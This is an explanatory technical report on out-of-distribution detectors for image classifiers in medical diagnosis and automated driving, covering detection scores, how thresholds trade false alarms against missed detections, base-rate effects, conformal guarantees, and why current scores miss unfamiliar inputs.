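# Out-of-distribution detectors in medical diagnosis and automated driving: false alarms, missed detections and why a detector is not enough alone

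## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector is a program that runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs that look unlike the model's training data, so that the system can withhold the model's answer. Engineers propose these detectors mostly for settings where a wrong answer can injure someone, such as medical diagnosis and automated driving. The detector scores how unfamiliar each input looks and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It can raise a false alarm over an input that the model would have handled well, or it can miss an input on which the model's answer is useless, which is called a missed detection.

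### Why a classifier answers anyway

Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a neural network to distinguish cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) from pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. On test images that showed one or the other, the network was correct 88.8% of the time. The researchers then gave it X-rays of patients who had a fracture but neither of these findings. Any answer it gave was wrong because it had only those two labels to choose from.

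The same problem arises in a car's camera system. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) discusses a model that another group trained on Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes. The model assigns every pixel to one of a fixed list of classes, such as road, car or person. Dogs are not on the list, so when a dog crosses the road, the model assigns its pixels to one of the listed classes anyway.

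Nor will the model necessarily look unsure about it. A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

These probabilities add up to one over the known classes, whatever the picture shows. The exponential also turns modest gaps between the logits into near-certainty. With two classes, a lead of 3 gives the leading class a probability of about 95%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that recognizes handwritten digits, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. That percentage measures how far the leading class is ahead of the others, not whether the picture belongs to any of them.

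Both cases stem from what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, which is that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Developers train and test most models on that assumption, but it does not hold in hospitals or on roads.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Inputs can depart from the training data in two main ways. One is covariate shift, in which the inputs look different but the correct answers stay the same, as when a new scanner changes how a pneumothorax looks in an image but not the diagnosis. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe it as a change in $p(x)$, the distribution of inputs, without a change in $p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of labels given an input. Their example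 is a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) lists the imaging view, image quality, acquisition protocol and patient group as things that can shift in this way, often because the images come from a different hospital.

In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class for which the model has no label, as with the fracture and the dog. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, so an input can be far from the training data on either axis or on both, as with a dog crossing at night. After a covariate shift alone, one of the model's labels is still correct and the model may well choose it, but after a semantic shift none of its labels is correct.

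Most research on OOD detection concentrates on semantic shift, which here always means new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, even counts covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, on the ground that a classifier ought to recognise a blurry dog as a dog. A hospital that wants a warning about a badly exposed scan would draw the line elsewhere, so where "in-distribution" ends is partly a choice. Researchers also use the terms differently. Ferreira's group calls new classes "novelty" and keeps "semantic shift" for known classes with unusual attributes, such as an overturned truck or pedestrians in winter clothes when the training pictures came from summer.

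Researchers also sort unfamiliar inputs by how close they are to the training data. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD images as those that differ from the training data only in their classes, and far-OOD images as those that also have an obviously different style. For a classifier of small photographs of animals and vehicles, photographs of bottles and apples are near-OOD, and pictures of digits or textures are far-OOD. The fracture X-ray is a near case because it comes from the same kind of machine and shows the same part of the body, but with a different condition. The grouping is partly circular, however, because for ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, Zhang's group could not tell from meaning alone which images were near, so they sorted the test sets by how hard they were for detectors.

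### From score to alarm

A detector has two parts, a scoring function $S$ and a threshold $\lambda$. It raises an alarm on an input $x$ when

$$S(x) \geq \lambda$$

and otherwise lets the model's answer through. Nearly all the research effort goes into $S$. Four scores recur throughout the literature, and all four work on a finished classifier without retraining it. In the formulas below a higher score always means a less familiar input (several of the original papers have the sign the other way round).

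The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_y p(y \mid x)$$

The detector treats an input as more unfamiliar when the winning class has a lower probability. The percentage means little by itself, but the detector only needs it to rank inputs correctly. It can therefore work even though pure noise got 91%, because genuine digits usually get a still higher probability.

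The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, goes back to the logits before softmax has rescaled them:

$$S(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a constant that can be left at 1. If every logit rises by 10, the softmax probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits, but the energy falls by 10. Large logits across all classes are a sign of familiar input, and softmax discards that information. In an example from Liu's group, a classifier of everyday objects gave one of its own test images a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. A weakness of the energy score is that some classes get larger logits than others regardless of the evidence in the picture. *TriScore* (2026), a recent method, keeps the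 energy formula but first subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data.

The other two scores measure distance. Just before it computes its logits, a network has reduced the image to a list of numbers, the feature vector $z(x)$, and images of the same class tend to have similar vectors. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean vector $\mu_c$ of the training images in each class $c$, together with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how widely the vectors scatter around their means and in which directions. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

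$$S(x) = \min_c \, (z(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z(x) - \mu_c)$$

Mahalanobis distance adjusts ordinary distance so that a step counts less in directions where the training images vary more. The method assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud, bell-shaped in every direction, and that all the clouds have the same shape.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on real feature vectors, and it failed. Their own score does without it. They scale every feature vector to length one, $u(x) = z(x)/\lVert z(x) \rVert$, and measure how far the new input lies from its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images:

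$$S(x) = \lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k = 50$, for example, an input counts as familiar if at least fifty training images lie close to it, whatever shape they form. But the system has to store the vectors of the training images and search them for each new input.

Developers set the threshold $\lambda$ last. They seldom have a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs the detector will encounter, so they usually use only familiar data and choose the value that lets 95% of it pass. The 95% figure is mathematically arbitrary, and moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed detections, and vice versa.

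### Four outcomes, and a muddle over their names

An input is either familiar or unfamiliar, and the detector either raises an alarm or does not:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |
| **Unfamiliar input** | Correct alarm | Missed detection |

Statisticians normally call the two errors false positives and false negatives, but these terms are ambiguous in this field because researchers disagree about which class is "positive". Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, treat familiar inputs as positive. Their false positive is an unfamiliar brain scan that the system accepts and labels as healthy or as Alzheimer's disease. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, treat the alarm as positive. Their false positive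 is a good input that the detector rejects, and their false negative is the dangerous error. A supplier who promised a hospital "a false positive rate below 5%" would be promising safety under the first convention and few interruptions under the second.

This report therefore uses *false alarm* and *missed detection* throughout, whatever terms the source uses. Some researchers instead want the detector to catch the model's mistakes, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The same terms apply to that task, but the rows of the table become "model right" and "model wrong". A false alarm is then an alarm on an input the model would have got right, and a missed detection is the lack of an alarm on an input it gets wrong.

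### Two measures of performance

The commonest measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct alarms against the share of false alarms as the threshold moves through all its possible values. The area under it has a plain meaning, which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one:

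$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}) > S(x_{\text{familiar}})\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the value is the same whichever class is called positive, so the confusion over names at least doesn't affect this measure.

The meaning of FPR95, short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", depends on which inputs count as positive. Liu's group and Sun's group treat familiar inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. It is therefore a missed-detection rate, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, and lower is better. Zhang and colleagues state the reverse convention, with unfamiliar inputs as positive. Under that wording, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that trigger false alarms when the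 detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs. This report uses the first meaning unless otherwise noted.

Sun and colleagues ran all four scores on one and the same network, a classifier of small photographs in ten classes, and used five other image collections as the unfamiliar inputs. The averages were these:

| Score | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.86 | 57.67 |
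| Energy | 93.05 | 38.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 86.50 | 37.94 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 94.55 | 29.15 |

The softmax score misses more than half of the unfamiliar images at this threshold, despite an AUROC above 90%. The Mahalanobis distance has the worst AUROC in the table but misses far fewer. AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that nobody would use, whereas a system in a clinic or a car runs at one. Neither AUROC nor the miss rate at a given threshold depends on how often unfamiliar inputs turn up. The five collections of unfamiliar images consisted of house numbers, textures and scenes, which are mostly far-OOD and should be easier to detect.

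### One component acts, another checks

*Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector using an older pattern from safety engineering, the doer and the checker. The doer is the network that reads the X-ray or finds the pedestrians. The detector is the checker, which watches the network and steps in when the network should not be trusted, but engineers do not expect it to give a better answer than the network. An OOD detector is one kind of runtime monitor, the general name for a checker that works while the system is in use.

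According to Ferreira and colleagues, such a monitor must detect that something is wrong and trigger a corrective action (the fallback), such as referring the scan to a doctor or braking the car. They add that a monitor should be simple, because simplicity makes it more reliable than the thing it monitors. OOD detectors fit this ideal rather badly. Many are themselves machine-learned components, as Cheng's group remark. All four scores above are also calculated from numbers produced by the network they are supposed to check, so the detectors that use them are much less independent than the pattern suggests.

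Cheng and colleagues try to state exactly what they require of the detector and the network. The detector must accept only inputs from the conditions the designers specified for the system, so if they exclude snow, it must not accept a snowy road. It must also raise an alarm whenever the network is uncertain of its prediction. An output of "uncertain" from the network counts as correct, and the predictions it makes with certainty must be wrong less often than some agreed limit.

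A detector that raised an alarm on every input would satisfy both of its requirements but be useless. Vishwakarma and colleagues make the same point about their own design, in which a human expert examines every flagged scan. Sending every scan to the expert would keep missed detections at zero but leave the model with no use. The detector must therefore also provide availability, meaning that it must let the model work on the inputs the model can handle.

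## How does the threshold trade one error against the other?

Whoever sets the threshold decides how much availability to give up for how much safety. An invented example makes the exchange easy to calculate.

### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a detector scores every scan in a clinic. The scores of familiar scans follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, or $N(2,1)$, and the scores of unfamiliar scans follow $N(0,1)$. A low score here means an unfamiliar scan, the reverse of the formulas in the previous section, so the detector raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold $t$. Real scores rarely follow such simple distributions, but Vishwakarma and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same kind of picture.

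If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$, the two error rates are

$$\text{false alarms} = \Phi(t-2), \qquad \text{missed detections} = 1-\Phi(t).$$

Moving $t$ cannot reduce both. For that the developers need a better score, one whose two curves lie further apart.

The AUROC of this detector is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, or about 92%, which is about as good as the detectors in Sun's comparison. If the clinic sets the threshold at 0.355 to hold false alarms at 5%, the detector misses about 36% of unfamiliar scans. If the clinic raises the threshold to 1.645 to hold missed detections at 5%, the detector flags about 36% of familiar scans. Getting both errors down to 5% would require the two means to be 3.29 apart instead of 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 99%.

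A clinic therefore can't tell from a detector's AUROC which errors to expect. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, criticise the field for comparing detectors while paying so little attention to the threshold. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and reward, for example, some detectors ranked anomalous moments well but were slow to cross their own alarm threshold, so a developer had to decide whether ranking, false alarms or speed mattered most.

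### What a low base rate does to the alarms

Each error rate is a share of one group of scans, but staff see counts. Suppose the clinic processes 10,000 scans and 1% of them are unfamiliar (the base rate $\pi$), which gives 100 unfamiliar scans and 9,900 familiar ones. The table gives the counts for the two thresholds above and for one halfway between the means.

| Threshold | Unfamiliar scans caught | Unfamiliar scans missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
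|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.355 (5% false alarms) | 64 | 36 | 495 | 11% |
| 1 (equal error rates) | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 1.645 (5% missed) | 95 | 5 | 3,576 | 2.6% |

At the lowest threshold, about eight of every nine alarms are false, although the detector flags only one familiar scan in twenty. At the highest, the staff would review 3,671 scans to find 95. Even the much better detector, with both errors at 5%, would be right in only 16% of its alarms. The last column follows from Bayes' rule. With a false-alarm rate $a$ and a missed-detection rate $m$,

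$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)a}.$$

The lack of an alarm is also weaker evidence than it may seem. At the 0.355 threshold, 36 of the 9,441 scans that pass are unfamiliar, so passing lowers the chance that a scan is unfamiliar from 1% to about 0.4%.

Benchmarks tend to hide this effect because they contain so many unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), for example, used one unfamiliar input for every five familiar ones in its tests. With that mixture, 72% of alarms at the 0.355 threshold would be correct. If 0.1% of inputs were unfamiliar, 1.3% of alarms would be correct with the same detector and threshold.

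Two recent papers on other kinds of detector show the size of the effect. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) tested one detector on three pools of data. In the two pools where genuine cases made up 100% and 82% of the items, its alarms were right 100% and 91% of the time. In the third, where genuine cases made up 10.5%, its alarms were right 18% of the time. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% for that pool, whereas averaging the first two results would have given about 95%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which concerns detectors of AI-generated images, calculates that at a base rate of 1%, only 13% of its combined detector's alerts would be right, compared with 57% for one of the simpler detectors it tested, because the combined detector had 9.4 times the false-alarm rate. When the base rate is low, the share of alarms that are right depends largely on the false-alarm rate. A car's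 cameras produce many images a second, so false alarms accumulate far faster in driving than in a clinic.

### Setting the threshold by cost

A low share of correct alarms does not by itself justify lowering the threshold. If a miss can kill a patient and a false alarm takes a radiologist two minutes to check, reviewing forty scans to find one unfamiliar scan may be worthwhile. Decision theory provides a rule for weighing the two errors.

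Let $C_{\text{false}}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a missed detection, and count correct decisions as free. Suppose a scan with score $s$ has probability $q$ of being unfamiliar. An alarm then has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_{\text{false}}$ and silence has an expected cost of $q\,C_{\text{miss}}$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

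By Bayes' rule, the odds on the left are the base-rate odds $\pi/(1-\pi)$ multiplied by the likelihood ratio $p_U(s)/p_F(s)$, which is how many times more common the score is among unfamiliar scans than among familiar ones. The detector should therefore raise an alarm when

$$\frac{p_U(s)}{p_F(s)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{false}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}}.$$

In the worked example the likelihood ratio is $e^{2-2s}$. If a miss costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm and the base rate is 1%, the best threshold is

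$$t = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{99}{r}.$$

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Familiar scans flagged | Unfamiliar scans missed | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 716 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 16% | 16% | 3,157 |
| 1,000 | 2.16 | 56% | 1.55% | 7,118 |

When a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false alarm, the best policy lets more than half of the unfamiliar scans through, because the extra false alarms from catching more would outweigh the misses avoided. When a miss is weighted 1,000 times as heavily, the best policy flags more than half of the familiar scans. Its total penalty is still lower than the 9,900 for flagging everything, but the model handles fewer than half of the scans without a doctor.

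We can also use the rule in reverse to find the assumptions behind an existing threshold about the base rate and the relative harm of the two errors. Developers who adopt the customary 95% threshold, which gives 5% false alarms, usually make these assumptions without knowing it. At a base rate of 1%, that threshold is the best choice only if a miss is about 27 times as harmful as a false alarm. At a base rate of 0.1%, the ratio must be about 275. If the base rate is 1% and a miss is actually 1,000 times as harmful, the customary threshold causes about five times as much harm on average as the best one.

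Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, prove a more general version, which also counts the model's mistakes on familiar inputs. They add the expected loss from such a mistake, $r(x)$, to the likelihood ratio, and the optimal system withholds its answer when

$$r(x) + (C_{\text{miss}} - C_{\text{caught}})\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_U(x)}{p_F(x)} > C_{\text{false}}.$$

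Here $C_{\text{caught}}$ is the cost of correctly flagging an unfamiliar input, which is rarely zero because someone still has to handle the input. If that cost is zero and the model never errs on familiar inputs, the formula reduces to the simpler rule. Otherwise, a good system needs two scores, one for how unfamiliar the input is and one for how likely the model is to make a mistake, and a detector that produces only one of them cannot be optimal in general.

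### What nobody knows before deployment

To apply the rule, a developer must know the distribution of detector scores for unfamiliar inputs, how often such inputs occur, and how much harm false alarms and missed detections each cause. Developers usually know none of these before the system goes into use.

The unfamiliar distribution is the hardest to obtain, since developers would normally have added any input they had foreseen and collected to the training data. They can still set the false-alarm rate without it, because $\Phi(t-2)$ depends only on familiar scores, but the missed-detection rate can then be almost anything. Suppose the threshold stays at 0.355 but the unfamiliar scans come from a different source. If their mean score is −2, because they look nothing like the training data, the detector misses about 1% of them. If their mean is 1, because they are a subtle near-OOD case, it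 misses 74%. The false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases, and the clinic could not detect the difference from the familiar data. Vishwakarma's group report missed-detection rates of 60% to 96% on the OpenOOD benchmark at thresholds of this kind.

*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that if a learning method sees only familiar inputs and makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, no amount of data guarantees that it will come close to the optimal rule. The result covers all possible distributions of unfamiliar inputs, including contrived ones, so a particular detector may still do well on the inputs it actually meets. The paper's remedy is to add unlabelled inputs recorded in real use, which mix familiar and unfamiliar cases. That requires the system, or at least its camera or scanner, to have been running in the place where the detector will work.

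Developers often tune detectors on another image collection that they treat as unfamiliar. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, object that this collection may not represent what the detector will later meet, and they propose a way to tune using only the network's training data. Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), in *Monitizer*, instead let the user choose which kind of unfamiliar image to tune for. Their software can, for instance, maximise the detection of blurry images while still accepting at least 70% of familiar ones. This approach depends on the user correctly guessing what the detector will meet. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, one of the detectors they compared had the best AUROC against random noise, at 89%, but an AUROC of 0% against digits with inverted colours, which means it ranked every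 inverted digit as more familiar than the real ones.

The base rate is no easier to estimate. The *SCOD* paper calls it unknown and often changing, and buying a second scanner may change a clinic's base rate overnight. Under the rule, an estimate that is ten times too low moves the threshold exactly as far as undervaluing a miss tenfold.

Franc's group point out that the consequences of different errors are often measured in different physical units, so there is no obvious way to put them on one scale. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing models that predict clinical risk, has the same difficulty with alarms for gradual drift in patient data. Its developers tried three alarm thresholds over 48 runs. In one group of patients, the strictest threshold produced no false alarms but delayed the real alarm, and a degraded model would have kept scoring patients in the meantime. The developers recommend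 no default threshold and write that "no statistic settles it", because the choice depends on the clinical harm from delay and the burden of review at each site.

### An experiment on choosing thresholds

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of how much worse monitors perform in practice when the threat is unknown. The monitors had to flag the model's mistakes, whether or not the input was familiar.

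The study used three collections of small images and, for each, two networks of different designs that another group had already trained. It attached four kinds of monitor to every network, including the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, for a total of 24 monitors. Each monitor was tested on nine threats: three sets of images of new classes, three covariate shifts (changed brightness, coarser pixels and blur) and three adversarial attacks, in which an attacker alters an image slightly so that the model gets it wrong.

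For every pairing of monitor and threat, the researchers chose the threshold on four different sets of tuning data:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and examples of the threat to come
- familiar images and examples of the eight other threats
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats

The researchers could tune each threshold on familiar images alone because the networks misclassify some of them, from about 7% in the easiest collection to 27% in the hardest. They then tested each threshold on separate images that contained the one threat being studied.

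They also had to decide what counts as a good threshold. They first used the F1 score, which combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of alarms that are right. In 116 of 864 trials, this led to a threshold that rejected every test image, so they repeated the whole experiment with two alternatives, F1 after rebalancing the tuning data and the g-mean. The g-mean is the square root of the product of the share of mistakes caught and the share of correct answers accepted.

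Thresholds did best when tuned with examples of the threat the detector would later face. Examples of other threats helped little. When the researchers compared the better version of each approach, tuning on familiar images alone gave a higher g-mean than tuning with the other threats added, and F1 did not differ significantly. They advise developers who cannot predict the threat to tune on familiar data alone and to use the g-mean.

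One case shows what the choice of tuning data can do. The monitor used the Mahalanobis score, the threat was an adversarial attack, and the AUROC was 85% throughout. With g-mean tuning, the three thresholds gave these errors:

| Tuning data | Mistakes missed | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images only | 9% | 32% |
| Familiar images and the coming threat | 12% | 29% |
| Familiar images and the other threats | 39% | 16% |

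The eight other threats spread the scores so widely that the tuning procedure put the threshold in the wrong place. The monitor then missed about four times as many mistakes as it did after tuning on familiar images. The researchers picked this case because the differences were large, so it isn't typical. They based their general conclusions on rankings across 216 pairings, which show the approach that tends to do better but not by how much.

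The study also tested the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of correct answers. Optimising the g-mean instead caught more mistakes and did better on both combined measures, but raised more false alarms. The g-mean also involves an assumption about how harmful each error is, because it gives the two error rates equal weight. In the worked example it would put the threshold at exactly 1, which at a base rate of 1% minimises expected harm only if a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm.

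### Capping one error instead of pricing both

People who can't agree on how serious a miss is may still agree on how many errors of one kind to tolerate. Franc's group formalized this idea in 2023. The user sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of unfamiliar ones to let through, and the optimal system makes as few mistakes as possible within those limits. This approach doesn't require a base rate or a weight for each outcome, but it does require unfamiliar data to check the second limit. The two limits may also be impossible to meet together, as 5% and 5% are in the worked example.

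Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Uncertainty-Based Failure Recognition for Object Detection*, apply a budget to the software that draws boxes around cars and pedestrians in a camera image. Each box has an estimate of how uncertain the software is about the object's class and position, and a filter deletes boxes whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. A deletion is a correct alarm if the box was wrong and a false alarm if it was correct. False alarms are unusually harmful here because they can remove a real pedestrian from the objects the car has detected.

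The developer can require the filter either to keep at least, say, 95% of correct boxes while deleting as many wrong ones as it can, or to delete at least 95% of wrong boxes while keeping as many correct ones as it can. The method draws the ROC curve from labelled validation images and finds the threshold that just meets the requirement. It also searches for the best weights for adding the two kinds of uncertainty.

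When the filter was allowed to discard 5% of correct boxes, it removed about 72% of the wrong boxes in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, and 38% in BDD100K, which has more varied weather and light. It removed about 46% in CODA, a collection of unusual road situations. Lowering the limit from 5% to 2% roughly halved the number of wrong boxes removed.

The base rate of wrong boxes matters here too. In KITTI the software drew only about 2 wrong boxes for every 100 correct ones, so for every 1,000 correct boxes the filter would delete about 50 of them to remove roughly 14 wrong ones. In BDD100K, with 31 wrong boxes per 100 correct ones, it would delete the same number of correct boxes but remove nearly 120 wrong ones. A 5% budget is hard to defend for KITTI unless a phantom object is much more dangerous than an overlooked one, and whoever sets the budget has to judge whether it is.

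### What conformal p-values guarantee

A threshold that lets 95% of a sample of familiar inputs pass may not let 95% of the next ones pass. Conformal methods close part of this gap with a proof that holds for any score, however oddly its values are distributed. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the procedure. The developer sets aside $n$ familiar inputs that played no part in training, known as the calibration set, and computes their scores. A new input $x$ then receives the p-value

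$$\hat{u}(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \leq s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where the numerator counts the calibration inputs that score as low as $x$ or lower. If 29 of 999 calibration scans do so, the p-value is 30/1,000, or 0.03. A detector that raises an alarm at 0.05 or below would flag this scan.

If the new scan is familiar, it is another draw from the same source as the 999 calibration scans, so it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing among the lowest 50 is therefore 5%. This holds as long as the calibration scans and the new familiar scan are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution.

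The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, but a clinic has only one. Bates and colleagues note that the false-alarm rate varies from set to set, following a Beta distribution that narrows as the sets get larger. With 99 calibration scans, the rate has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, so in the worked example the clinic could easily get 300 or 700 false alarms instead of 495. With 999 scans, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points. The researchers also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. These p-values are larger, so the detector misses more out-of-distribution scans. With 1,000 calibration points, for example, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

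Bates and colleagues also give a second guarantee, on the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure takes a batch of $m$ inputs, sorts their p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $k\alpha/m$, and flags those $k$ inputs. They prove that, on average, no more than a share $\alpha$ of the flagged inputs are familiar. The procedure achieves this by raising fewer alarms, which seems to address the problem of the 11% but leaves more unfamiliar inputs undetected. In the worked example, a threshold at which half the alarms are right catches only 18 of the 100 unfamiliar scans, and one at which nine in ten are right catches fewer than two.

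Neither guarantee limits missed detections, because the proofs use no information about unfamiliar inputs. A score that ignored the scan and returned a random number would still produce valid p-values, with 5% false alarms and 95% missed detections. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) states more generally that, without prior information about the unfamiliar distributions a detector could face, nobody can guarantee how much it will catch.

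The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds when familiar inputs change. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) notes that developers often select calibration data with special care, or from only part of the population, so the data are no longer exchangeable with the inputs that arrive in use. Developers can correct for this by weighting each calibration point by how much more common such inputs are in use than in the calibration set, but they need to know how the inputs have shifted. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors calibrated on familiar training data, with no correction for the shift, raised 1.94 times the intended number of false alarms on familiar test data. At that rate, the clinic would have about 960 false alarms instead of the planned 495.

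Even a change in the mix of familiar cases can raise the false-alarm rate. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) observes that a single threshold produces different false-alarm rates for different classes. Suppose the rate is 2% for healthy scans and 8% for scans that show a known disease, and the clinic sets the threshold using equal numbers of each, for an overall rate of 5%. If the clinic later becomes a referral centre and four in five of its familiar scans show the disease, the overall rate rises to 6.8%. That adds about 178 false alarms per 10,000 scans, nearly three times the number of unfamiliar scans that the detector catches.

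## Why do detectors miss unfamiliar inputs, and have newer methods fixed it?

No threshold can separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones if both receive the same scores. The overlap in the worked example was an assumption. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that real scores overlap because they measure something other than unfamiliarity, and that the usual fixes don't solve this problem.

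### What the scores measure

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores measure how far an input's features are from those of the training images, and the softmax and energy scores measure roughly how unsure the network is about which label to choose. Neither kind measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. The scores work as well as they do because unfamiliar inputs often have distant features and unsure predictions, but Li's group found clear cases in which they have neither.

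In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart. It reached 95% accuracy, and they then showed it dogs. The dogs' feature vectors almost entirely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. A furry body is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so nothing in training pushed the network to learn how cats differ from dogs. The softmax and energy scores can't supply the missing information, because they use logits that the network computes from the same feature vector.

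A second network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. A network can also have low confidence on familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, although the network may name only one. Li's group compared photographs that human annotators had given more than one label with pictures of new classes. The confidence scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60%, so a threshold that caught most of the new classes would also raise false alarms on many of the familiar photographs.

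Failures are easy to find in networks with only two or three classes because these networks have so little to learn. Tests on networks trained to recognize all 1,000 ImageNet classes are therefore stronger evidence.

### How much of the error a better score could remove

For these tests, Li and colleagues used four networks and three collections of unfamiliar images. Textures contains surface patterns, and iNaturalist contains photographs of plants and animals. ImageNet-OOD, the hardest of the three, contains pictures from ImageNet's much larger parent collection that show none of the 1,000 classes.

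The researchers first tested how well any detector could do with the features these networks compute. They trained a linear classifier to tell familiar feature vectors from unfamiliar ones, using labelled examples from the same collection it would be tested on, which a real detector would not have. Even this "oracle" could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder collections, and the researchers call the remaining error irreducible for every method that uses the same features. That slightly overstates the result, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a nearest-neighbour score is not restricted to one. Still, a detector that has seen only familiar images is unlikely to do much better than a classifier trained on labelled examples of both kinds.

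A second part of the error comes from features that separate the two groups but are obscured by hundreds that don't, because the Mahalanobis score adds up differences in every direction, relevant or not. Li's group applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the familiar and unfamiliar vectors together. They kept whichever number of directions between 32 and 256 worked best, and the AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

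A developer can't get that gain without examples of the inputs the detector will face, and directions chosen using one set of examples don't work as well for other inputs. With one network, the 32 directions chosen with the help of ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but worsened detection of the other two collections. Dang's group found much the same when they tuned thresholds, with examples helping mainly against the threat they represent.

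Together, these weaknesses cause many misses at the usual threshold. Across 14 networks and the three collections, the softmax score missed 66.5% of unfamiliar images on average, and the other confidence scores missed over 60%. On the "striped" pictures in Textures, every method the researchers tried did about as well as chance.

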